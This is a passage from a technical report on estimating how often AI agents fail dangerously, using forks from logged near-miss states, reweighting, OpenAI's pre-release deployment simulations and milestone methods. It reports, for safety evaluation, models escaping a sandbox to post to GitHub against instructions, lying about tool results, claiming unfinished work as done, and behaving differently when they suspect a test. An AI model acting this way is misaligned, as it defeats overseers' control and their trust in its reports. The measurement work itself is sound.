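Testers can sometimes work out inclusion probabilities that they didn't set. If they sampled states by the clock, the weight is one divided by the number of turns the agent spent in the near-miss set. If they have only the runs that ended safely, the chance that a state appears is 1 − q(s), which they can estimate from forks. For the company, the weights are 1/0.40 = 2.5 for a severe state and 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11 for a mild one, and they add up to

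8 × 2.5 + 162 × 1.11 ≈ 200

The testers can therefore infer from 170 harmless episodes that about 30 others ended in deletion, and that the conditional failure rate is 30/200, or 15%. But this inference doesn't work for a state from which the agent always deletes the data, because such a state never appears in a harmless episode.

If they have only the failed runs, the inclusion probability is q(s) itself. Weighting the company's 30 failed episodes by 1/q(s) also gives the right answer:

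30 / (12/0.60 + 18/0.10) = 30/200 = 0.15

This correction is much more fragile because it depends on estimating small probabilities accurately. With only five forks, a mild state has a 59% chance of producing no deletions. If that happens, its estimated q(s) is zero and its weight is infinite. The company would do better to find the 170 safe episodes in its log.

### When a few states carry most of the weight

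A state with a very low inclusion probability gets a very large weight, so a single draw can determine the result. Suppose a reviewer labels 20 of the company's states as severe and 180 as mild, but five in each group are mislabeled. The testers fork all 20 states labeled severe and only two of those labeled mild, so each of those two gets a weight of 90.

About 95% of the time, the two states with large weights are both mild, and the weighted average is about 13.8%, even with unlimited forks. About 5% of the time, one of them is severe, and the average rises to about 36%. Over many repetitions the estimates average 15%, but most are a little too low and the rest are far too high. A team that got 13.8% would also see similar results from both states and might wrongly conclude that the estimate was precise.

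If the testers drew 20 of the 180 states instead of two, each drawn state would have a weight of 9. A hidden severe state would then move the estimate by about 2 percentage points instead of 22. Some testers cap large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it toward the states they were more likely to choose. Giving every state a reasonable chance of selection from the start is usually better.

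### States with no chance of selection

Weighting can't correct for states that testers had no chance of choosing. If the company forks only its severe states, the failure probability of the other 180, the mild ones, could be anything from 0 to 100%. The average over all 200 states could then be anywhere from 6% to 96%, and the rate of deletion through near misses could be from 1.2 to 19.2 in 10,000. The company can narrow that range only by forking some mild states or making an assumption about them. Weighting also can't correct for near misses that a detector failed to flag, since they aren't on the list that testers draw from.

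States can also drop out because testers can't rebuild them. Tian and colleagues trained a small language model to do tasks by typing terminal commands, starting many of its practice runs just before a step where it had made a mistake. They selected 640 such points, 80 for each of eight common mistakes. They rebuilt each one by replaying the recorded commands, as Shen and colleagues did, and kept it only if every command produced exactly the same output. Of the 640, 219 (34%) passed. Tian and colleagues warn that discarding environments that behave unpredictably may bias the training data.

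If only 34% of the company's 200 near-miss states passed this check, it could fork 68 of them. Suppose the failure rate across these 68 averaged 15%. With no information about the other 132, the average over all 200 could be anywhere from about 5% to 71%.

The missing states may well be more dangerous than the rest. Commands can give different results when rerun because of the time, randomness or network conditions, and an agent using a live production server depends on all of these. Suppose 80% of the company's mild states pass the check but only 20% of its severe ones do. The remaining 144 mild and 4 severe states have an average failure probability of about 11.4%, so the estimated deletion rate falls from 3 to about 2.3 in 10,000.

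The testers could correct this by giving each remaining severe state a weight of 5 and each remaining mild one a weight of 1.25. This assumes that, within each group, the states that passed the check are as dangerous as the ones that failed it. The testers can't test this assumption with their existing forks, because none started from states that failed. If they have saved copies of the container's memory and files for a few of those states, they could fork from these and see whether the results differ.

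### Finding failures and comparing fixes

Testers who want examples of failure have good reason to choose dangerous states. Forks from the company's severe states produce four times as many deletions as the same number of forks from a random sample of its near misses.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduces DIVERT, a system that tests customer service agents against a language model playing the customer. DIVERT saves the complete state before each customer message. Another model then reads the finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behavior most. It writes three replacements, and DIVERT restarts from the saved state with the one least similar to the original.

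In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a flight but had no proof of insurance. The agent followed its rules and passed the case on without canceling. DIVERT restarted the conversation from an earlier point and had the customer supply an insurance confirmation number. This time the agent canceled the reservation, even though the company's records showed no insurance.

Nakash and colleagues compared twelve full conversations per task with a mix of eight full conversations and four branches. The full conversations produced 13.6 failures for every 100,000 tokens the agent wrote, and the mixed design produced 16.2. The average number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81. Branching without rewriting the customer's message produced 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, but it found failures in only 75 tasks.

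These figures measure how many failures each method finds per token, not how often an ordinary conversation fails. A branch reuses the beginning of a conversation, so it needs fewer new tokens. If it takes half as many tokens as a full conversation and fails equally often, it produces twice as many failures per token. DIVERT takes the original conversations in turn, so it doesn't favor the ones that failed, but a model still chooses where to branch and what the customer writes. To calculate a failure rate, Nakash and colleagues would need to know the probability that each branching point was selected and estimate how often real customers send such messages.

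A selective sample is also useful for testing a fix. Suppose the company adds a confirmation step that halves the chance of deletion from every state. With severe states, the deletion rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the testers need about 42 forks of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a random sample of near misses, the rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, and they need about 280 forks of each version. The sample sizes are calculated as if the forks were independent.

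But the size of the improvement may not carry over to other states. If the confirmation step helps only in severe states, the average failure rate over all 200 states falls from 15% to 12%, a reduction of a fifth instead of a half. The company should fork both versions from some mild states before it predicts how many deletions the fix will prevent.

Tian and colleagues used selected states to check whether their training had worked. For each of four common mistakes, they took 20 new points where the original model had made that mistake and ran 16 continuations from each. One of the mistakes, making false claims about tests, recurred in 26.7% of the original model's continuations and 8.1% of the trained model's. A second judge model, which was not used for the training rewards, found a similar drop, from 29.8% to 11.7%.

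The selection effect that Anthropic described could explain part of this improvement. The researchers picked these points because the original model had made mistakes there, so a trained model that made just as many mistakes elsewhere would also look better. Results for TMax-4B, which other researchers trained from the same original model by a different method, suggest the effect is small here. The points weren't picked for TMax-4B's mistakes either, yet it made false claims about tests in 22.5% of continuations, much closer to the original model's 26.7%. It also printed binary files as text about five times as often as the original model, so a different model can also look worse at these points.

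## When logged states come from a different agent or environment

A fair sample from a log gives the right average for the agent that produced the log. Suppose the company switches its agent to a newer model and wants a forecast before release. The new agent has no log yet, so the testers start it from a random sample of the old agent's 200 near-miss states. The forecast can be wrong because the new agent may reach a different mix of near misses, or because the testers' replica may respond differently from the live system.

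### The difference between two averages

Suppose the new agent, like the old one, deletes the data in 60% of continuations from severe states and 10% from mild ones. But it keeps working after errors that made the old agent give up, so it more often finds stray credentials just when they would get it past an obstacle. Half of its near misses are severe, compared with 10% in the old log. Its conditional failure rate is

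0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.35

while forks from the old states give 0.15.

Write P_old(s) and P_new(s) for the two agents' entrance distributions, and q(s) for the new agent's failure probability from state s. The error is the difference between two averages of the same q(s):

error = the sum, over all s, of (P_old(s) − P_new(s)) × q(s)

For the company this is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, and more forks from the old states won't reduce it.

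If the reach rate stayed at 0.2%, the new agent would delete production data through stray credentials in 7 of 10,000 episodes, and the testers would have forecast 3. But the reach rate will probably change too. Suppose the new agent enters 20 severe states per 100,000 episodes, as before, but only 20 mild ones. Half of its near misses are still severe, but the reach rate is now 0.04% and the deletion rate is 1.4 in 10,000. Compared with the old agent, the conditional failure rate has more than doubled, while the deletion rate has fallen by more than half.

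Testers who know roughly how far apart the two mixes are can limit the error. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the smallest share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the company it is

½ × (|0.10 − 0.50| + |0.90 − 0.50|) = 0.40

Moving a share of probability between states changes the average by at most that share times the range of q(s), so

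size of error ≤ total variation distance × (highest q(s) − lowest q(s))

Here the limit is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The actual error equals this limit because all the probability that moved went from the least dangerous kind of state to the most dangerous. Testers who know nothing about the range of q(s) have to assume the range is 1, which gives a limit of 0.40.

The bound is much less useful for rare failures. If the old states give a conditional failure rate of 0.1%, and 1% of near misses shift to states where failure is certain, the total variation distance is only 0.01. But the true failure rate is then about 1.1%, 11 times the forecast.

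The distance is also hard to measure, because no two long transcripts are identical. Testers can sort states into groups, as the company does, or train a classifier to tell old states from new ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has accuracy (1 + distance)/2, which is 70% in the company's case. So if a classifier reaches 70% on examples it wasn't trained on, the distance is about 0.40 or more. If it does no better than chance, the distance may still be above zero, because a better classifier might tell the states apart.

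### The same state with a different agent

The calculation assumed that both agents have the same probability q(s) of failing from a given state s. The new agent's q(s) may be quite different, so the testers need to run new forks with that agent.

Anthropic found large differences between models when it replayed its cybersecurity incidents with other models, sampling one new turn from each of several decision points. When Mythos 5 had committed to uploading a malicious software package, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed 100% of the time. At a decision point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, but the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. A severity label that a tester assigns to a state after watching one model may therefore be too high or too low for another.

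### Weighting old states to match a new agent

If testers can estimate the new mix, they can correct the average by giving each old state the weight

w(s) = P_new(s) / P_old(s)

This is density-ratio weighting. A severe state gets a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5, and a mild one gets 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. The weighted average over the old states is

0.10 × 5 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.56 × 0.10 ≈ 0.35

The calculation resembles inverse-probability weighting, but testers have to estimate how often a new agent will reach a state, even though they often know the probability that they selected it.

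Testers can estimate the share of severe states with a small, closely monitored trial. Suppose the new agent runs 20,000 ordinary episodes and enters the near-miss set in 40 of them, 20 of which are severe. The 95% interval for the severe share is then 35% to 65%. If severe states lead to failure 60% of the time and the others 10%, the conditional failure rate is between about 28% and 42%. The testers only have to sort the 40 new states into two groups, which is much easier than rebuilding them. If they can rebuild them, forking from the new states is safer because it doesn't depend on the sorting.

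A classifier can also supply the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new states and its probabilities are accurate, a state's weight is the probability that it is new divided by the probability that it is old. For a severe state, these probabilities are 83% and 17%, which again gives a weight of 5.

### Where the weights break down

Reweighting logged states cannot account for states that the old agent never reached. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then used it to post results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post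 them only to Slack. Logs from the earlier models would contain the point where the sandbox blocked the agent, but few or none of the states that the new model reached during the following hour.

If 20% of the new agent's near misses have no counterpart in the old log, and the other 80% have a weighted average failure rate of 35%, the overall conditional failure rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%.

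Even when every kind of state appears in the log, very unequal weights leave the estimate depending on a few states. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of equally weighted states is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 20 severe states at a weight of 5 and 180 mild ones at 0.56, the company's 200 states give an estimate about as precise as 72 equally weighted states would. If the old log had contained only two severe states, each would need a weight of 50, and the estimate would be only about as precise as one from eight equally weighted states.

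The problem gets worse if testers calculate the ratio from whole transcripts. If the environment is unchanged, they divide the new model's probability of writing each of the agent's outputs by the old model's, then multiply the results together. If the new model is 10% more likely to write each of 50 outputs, the ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely each time, the ratio is about 0.005. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate users, includes a theorem about a similar explosion in variance when the agent differs from the one in the logs. One remedy it tests is to give the simulated user the new agent's instructions as well.

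Sorting states into a few groups keeps the weights moderate, but it assumes that old and new states in the same group are equally likely to lead to failure. Suppose the new agent typically reaches a severe state after ten failed workarounds, while the old agent reached one after two. If the longer history makes deletion more likely, a weight of 5 corrects the number of severe states, but the estimated probability of failure from those states is still too low. Testers can check the assumption only by running forks from some of the new agent's own states.

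### When the rebuilt environment behaves differently

An imperfect environment changes q(s) itself. Let q_replica(s) be the failure probability in the testers' replica and q_live(s) the probability in the live system. The total error then splits into two sums over all states:

- State mismatch: the sum of (P_old(s) − P_new(s)) × q_replica(s)
- Environment mismatch: the sum of P_new(s) × (q_replica(s) − q_live(s))

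Suppose the company's replica contains only a few customer records, and the agent often notices this and stops. Severe states then lead to deletion in 40% of forks in the replica, compared with 60% in the live system, while mild states stay at 10% in both. Forks from the old states in the replica give a forecast of 13%. Forks from the new mix of states would give 25% in the replica and 35% in the live system. The forecast is therefore 22 percentage points too low. The difference in states accounts for 12 of those points, and the difference in environment accounts for the other 10.

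The two errors can also cancel out. If the replica instead raised the rate for mild states to 32% and left severe ones at 60%, forks from the old states would give 34.8%, which is almost exactly right. The company would have no warning that its next forecast might be far off.

To measure environment mismatch alone, testers can put the old agent back into its own logged states and compare the forks' failure rate with the rate in the log. If 30 of the company's 200 logged near misses ended in deletion, the 95% interval for the live rate is about 11% to 21%. A fork rate of 15% would be consistent with this, while 7% would suggest a problem with the replica. The log must contain enough failures for the comparison, so if failures are rare, testers may have to compare rates of a more common behavior, such as attempting a login.

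Researchers can also test one part of an environment at a time. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gave a simulated customer the real conversation up to 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's turns, and had it write the next message. The researchers scored this message and the real customer's message the same way. Both messages followed the same history, so earlier differences in the conversation could not affect the comparison. For the same reason, the test can't measure how small differences build up when the simulation runs freely for many turns.

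### OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations

The largest published test of these problems comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who tried to predict, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. They chose users' messages uniformly at random from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that point (the prefix), and had the new model write the next response. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded that response. The forecast for each kind of misbehavior was the share of responses that showed it, adjusted slightly to avoid forecasts of zero. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real responses.

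The forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and extremism. The other nine were behaviors such as inventing facts, lying about tool results, and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

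The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers registered their predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved their method and registered new predictions on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until April 21, so the forecasts were still blind to the outcomes. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, calls the forecasts pre-registered but doesn't mention the revision.

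The team also found and corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, so the final figures are no longer fully blind. The corrections made both comparison methods look better.

### Comparison with prompts chosen for past failures

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In this report's terms, its starting states come from failed runs, and its failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced harassment on 29.4% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.0704% of live responses, a rate about 400 times lower.

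Such a test might still predict whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers checked this on 13 cases in which the live rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. The regenerated conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 of 10 for the regenerated conversations and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

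The other misses are harder to dismiss. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts, which are a set of old failures, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in ordinary live conversations.

Across all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the regenerated conversations were right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Regeneration predicted the GPT-5.4 rates themselves better in 6 of 9 categories. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say not to treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

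### The forecast that nothing would change

Regeneration had less success against a simpler method, which predicts that the new model will have the same live rate as the previous one. Regeneration did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score penalized each forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count, so forecasts of common behaviors had the most influence.

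| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rates are per 100,000 responses. Regeneration predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two categories nearly canceled each other out in the total score, and most of the remaining deficit came from the error on the calculator behavior.

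Regeneration helped most where the model's behavior had changed. It gave a better forecast than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3of the 9 that changed less. The researchers think their method has a fixed bias, which causes the most error when the rate stays the same. A company can't use this pattern to choose a method in advance because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

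The forecasts were still informative about the size of each rate. Across 60 forecasts over three releases, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. An error of that size would be small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, but the largest errors were more than ten times the median.

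### Separating the two sources of error

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of forecast error by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own live conversations. The forecasts from GPT-5.2's prefixes and from GPT-5.4's prefixes use the same model and test environment, so the difference between them measures state mismatch. The difference between the forecasts from GPT-5.4's own prefixes and its live rates measures environment mismatch.

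For the largest errors, the environment mattered more. The worst forecast underestimated the calculator behavior 21-fold. The researchers estimate that no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in that forecast. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating responses and the software that served real users, and they say they have since fixed it.

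The 2.5-fold figure applies to neighboring models in one family, both answering ordinary ChatGPT users. Each prefix ends with a user's message, and users probably don't change their requests much when one model replaces another. An agent may reach a near-miss state after dozens of its own actions without a user message in between, so the states logged from an old agent could differ much more from those a new agent would reach.

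User behavior also changes over time. In a typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions during the period may partly explain this. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

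An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that its environment is a test. When classifying transcripts as real use or evaluations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of regenerated ones as evaluations. For each of six groups of conventional tests, the rate was at least 98.9%. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of live responses and 0.007% of regenerated ones, compared with 26.8% in one set of tests for scheming.

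### Simulating an agent's tools

The ChatGPT forecasts left out most of what makes a coding agent hard to restart. To study those difficulties, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex and regenerated the final turn of each, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools.

The simulator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result when a command matched. It could also reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that had been down. The researchers consider such faults important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. The original session helps less when the new model takes a different path, which is when a forecast is most useful.

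With this and the other aids described earlier, the simulated continuations fooled a judge model, another copy of GPT-5.4, about half the time. But that result only shows that this judge could not tell them from real ones. A simulated error message can look realistic and still be wrong about whether a stolen password works, and a small mistake like that could change the company's deletion rate more than hundreds of formatting mistakes.

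A comparison of failure rates is more direct evidence. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, the rates of misbehavior were similar to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the margin of error. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report how this forecast compared with GPT-5.5's later behavior. They also used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and sessions with missing code may differ.

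### Old public conversations as starting states

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

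That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but the average combines very different results for chat and agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll separately examined six categories that they considered closest to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Ratios between very small rates can be extreme, but results for these categories were also significantly worse on a second measure that allows for sampling noise.

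About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Density-ratio weighting could give the longer conversations more weight, but it couldn't add the long tool-use sessions that the collection lacks.

### From one response to a rare failure

The OpenAI forecasts are rates per response, but the company needs a rate per episode. If a behavior occurs in 35.2 of 100,000 responses and each episode has 50 responses, the share of episodes that contain it could be anywhere from 0.035%, if it fills every response in a few episodes, to 1.76%, if it never occurs twice in the same episode. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But they were forecasting behavior that a grader could see in a single response, whereas an agent may take many steps to delete a database after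 it finds a password.

Their prefixes also come from ordinary traffic, and very few would be near misses. A uniform sample of 100,000 turns from the company's log would include only about four at which the agent first acquires stray credentials. The company expects 6 deletions per million turns by this route, or about 1 in 167,000. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so even this fairly common failure is only slightly more frequent than the limit.

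For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the prefixes that are likely to lead to misbehavior, then correcting for the bias. OpenAI's LASER tool could help find these prefixes. OpenAI describes it as a combination of simple classifiers and reasoning models that picks out high-value data for safety evaluation. To calculate a failure rate from the prefixes it selects, testers would need to know each prefix's chance of selection.

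Williams and colleagues add that even a corrected sample would miss failures that come from a new model's abilities or tools if the old prefixes give it no occasion to use them. For example, if the company's new agent could create its own production credentials, no state in the old log would show what it does with them.

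## When starting states are built by hand

The company can still test an agent that can create its own production credentials, but it has to build the starting state itself. Its testers write a transcript in which the agent, stuck on a permission error, has just created an administrator password for the production database, and they set up matching files and a replica server. In 200 forks from this state, the agent deletes the production data 50 times, which gives a failure probability of 25% (95% interval 20% to 31%).

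### What a constructed state leaves out

A log may lack a dangerous state because the agent is new or the state is very rare. For the worst failures, waiting for an example is also unacceptable. For instance, a company may want to know what its agent would do after copying itself to an outside server, but the first time this happens could be a disaster.

To forecast deletions, the testers would also need to know how often the agent creates a password like this, and they can't get that rate from any log. Reweighting doesn't help, because it requires the same rate.

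The agent may also reach the near-miss state differently than the testers imagined. People tend to write short, tidy transcripts, but the real agent might create a password only after 40 turns of failed workarounds, when it already has a plan for using it. If it deleted the data in half of those episodes, the 25% would be half the correct figure.

### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and co-authors, Google DeepMind, 2024) bases an estimation method on constructed states. It tests agents on tasks such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure, where success is the outcome testers fear. The agents of the time almost never completed these tasks.

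*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the milestone method, in which testers divide a task into steps, or milestones, that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, they use a human-written solution to set up the environment as if the agent had completed the earlier ones. They run the agent several times from there and record how often it passes. They then multiply these rates to estimate the chance that the agent completes the whole task. Multilevel splitting multiplies rates in the same way, but starts each later stage from states that the agent reached instead of from a person's work.

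The method can produce very low limits from very few runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task with four milestones on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, Phuong and co-authors calculated a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one try. They assumed beforehand that every success probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each milestone. If forty runs of the whole task had all failed, the same kind of calculation would have given a limit of about 9%. The first limit is much lower because it comes from multiplying four small numbers, so it depends heavily on whether that multiplication is justified.

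### Success by another route

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that involved typing terminal commands, running Python code, and solving logic and math problems. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the result of the previous one, which should suit the method. GPT-4o did most of the tasks, and GPT-3.5-turbo did some of the easier ones. For each task, the researchers ran the agent 100 times from beginning to end and 100 times at each milestone. They then multiplied the milestone success rates together and compared the result with the success rate in the full runs.

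At first, a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. The true rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When every run with a correct final answer counted as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

The cause was that agents also succeeded by other routes. The product covers only runs that pass every milestone in order, but an agent can fill in a crossword in any order or start debugging a large program in several different places. In one math problem, the milestone called for kilometers per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

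The company's figure of 3 in 10,000, calculated by multiplication, is too low as an overall rate for the same reason. An agent that creates its own credentials would add another route to failure that this figure leaves out.

This experiment mainly tested the fixed route, because the researchers usually started later milestones from runs that had passed the previous one. On one task, where only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, all with poor work, they tried starting from a person's solution instead. This raised the estimated success rate for the whole task, which had been too low, to 4.3%, compared with one success in 100 full runs. The 95% interval for the full runs is 0.2% to 5.4%, which includes 4.3%, so this is only weak evidence that the person's solution made the task too easy.

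Phuong and co-authors had another method for milestones that an agent couldn't pass. The software lists several possible next actions, from most to least likely, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. An action in position i gets a probability of

1 / (i(i + 1))

This method is meant to assign a reach probability to a state that the agent needed help to reach. The first action on the list gets a probability of only 1/2, even if nearly every action would have worked, so ten such easy steps would give an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates correlated little with the true success rates and were consistently too low.

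### What forty failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a deployed agent can make before its chance of completing the four-milestone task exceeds 1%. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt, so a run that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts. The answer depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases.

The first step is to find the highest success probabilities consistent with forty failures. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, all forty tests fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, which is therefore the upper bound on p at 97.5% confidence. The probabilities could differ across the four milestones, but their product is largest when they are equal.

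Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could fit, and the agent completes any particular one with probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. Therefore

P(completing the task) ≤ (B − 3) × 0.00006

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula overestimates the risk slightly, because a streak can start only at the beginning or after a failure, not halfway through another streak. With a computer-assisted proof, the researchers raised the limit to 185, the most that this method can support with this record.

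If the agent keeps every milestone it passes, the four successes don't have to be consecutive. They can fall among ten attempts in 210 ways, compared with only seven if they had to come in a row. At p = 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty failures are enough to certify only 10 attempts.

The bound also covers a task with a checkpoint halfway, where a failure erases only the progress since the checkpoint. The last column of the table shows the total number of failed tests across the four milestones that testers would need to certify a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts.

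| What a failure erases | Attempts that forty failures certify | Failed tests needed for a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 with the computer-assisted proof | About 1,200 |
| Progress since a halfway checkpoint | 20 | About 31,000 |
| Nothing | 10 | About 16 million |

How much of a coding agent's progress carries over between episodes depends partly on the software around the agent. Nothing carries over if every episode starts in a fresh container with no memory, but if the agent can save a password in a shared notes file, a later episode can continue from there. Giving an agent memory could therefore make an old test result much less reassuring, even if the agent is no more capable at any single step.

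### The transport assumption

These limits apply to an agent in use only under conditions that the tests don't check. The agent must have no other route and must not skip a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher in use than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run. They call this the transport assumption because it lets results from the prepared states apply to the states the agent reaches in use. It can fail if the prepared states are unrepresentative, the agent improves with practice, or something the testers can't see affects several attempts at once.

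With only one stage, the condition is easy to write down. Let c be a constructed near-miss state. The conditional failure rate is an average of q(s) over the states that the agent enters, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. So if q(c) is at least as high as q(s) for every near-miss state s that the agent reaches in use,

conditional failure rate ≤ q(c)

Suppose the company's testers build the most tempting stray-credentials state they can think of, and the agent deletes the data in 75% of forks. Severe states in the log have a failure probability of 60% and mild ones 10%, so the condition holds. Multiplying 75% by the reach rate of 0.2% gives a limit of 15 deletions through stray credentials in 10,000 episodes. The true figure is 3, so the limit is correct but loose. If the testers had built a less tempting state with a failure probability of 12%, it would have been more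 dangerous than 180 of the 200 logged states, but its failure probability would still have been below the 15% average for all 200.

People can't reliably tell by looking which state is the most dangerous. Small details of a transcript can matter a great deal, as they did when Anthropic reran its cybersecurity incidents.

A log lets testers check the condition approximately. Suppose they fork many times from each of 200 randomly chosen near-miss states and find none more dangerous than c. By the rule of three, up to about 1.5% of the states that the agent reaches could still be more dangerous. If all of those led to certain failure, the conditional failure rate could be as high as

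0.985 × q(c) + 0.015

This hardly changes the limit when q(c) is 75%, but raises it to 1.6%, sixteen times as high, when q(c) is 0.1%. Testers can't make the check if the agent has never reached such a state, which is often why they had to construct one.

### A hidden common cause

With several stages, it isn't enough for the condition to hold on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with a two-milestone task in which the agent keeps its progress and makes two attempts. A hidden factor, fixed before the agent starts, is present with probability r. Every attempt succeeds if the factor is present and fails if it is absent.

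An agent that passes the first milestone must have the hidden factor, so it is certain to pass the second, and the true probability of completing the task is r. Testers who start afresh at each milestone measure a success rate of r both times and multiply the two to get r². If r is 1%, they report 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. With four milestones they would report 1 in 100 million, although the true probability would be unchanged.

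For the company, the hidden factor could be a line in some users' instructions telling the agent never to stop and ask for help. An agent with this instruction may be more likely both to look for credentials and to use them. If testers write a new transcript for each stage and choose the instructions separately each time, they lose this correlation. Forking from states the agent reached in the previous stage preserves it, because the saved state includes the instructions. This is one reason the product of stage rates is unbiased only when each stage starts from such states.

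Common causes can remove the whole advantage of testing in stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) on systems that fail only when all their components fail, just as an agent completes the task only if it passes every milestone. If the stages can depend on each other in any way, forty failed tests spread over four milestones support no stronger limit than the 9% or so supported by forty failed runs of the whole task.

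### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently in a constructed state because it suspects a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 in ordinary use was about 0.02% of responses.

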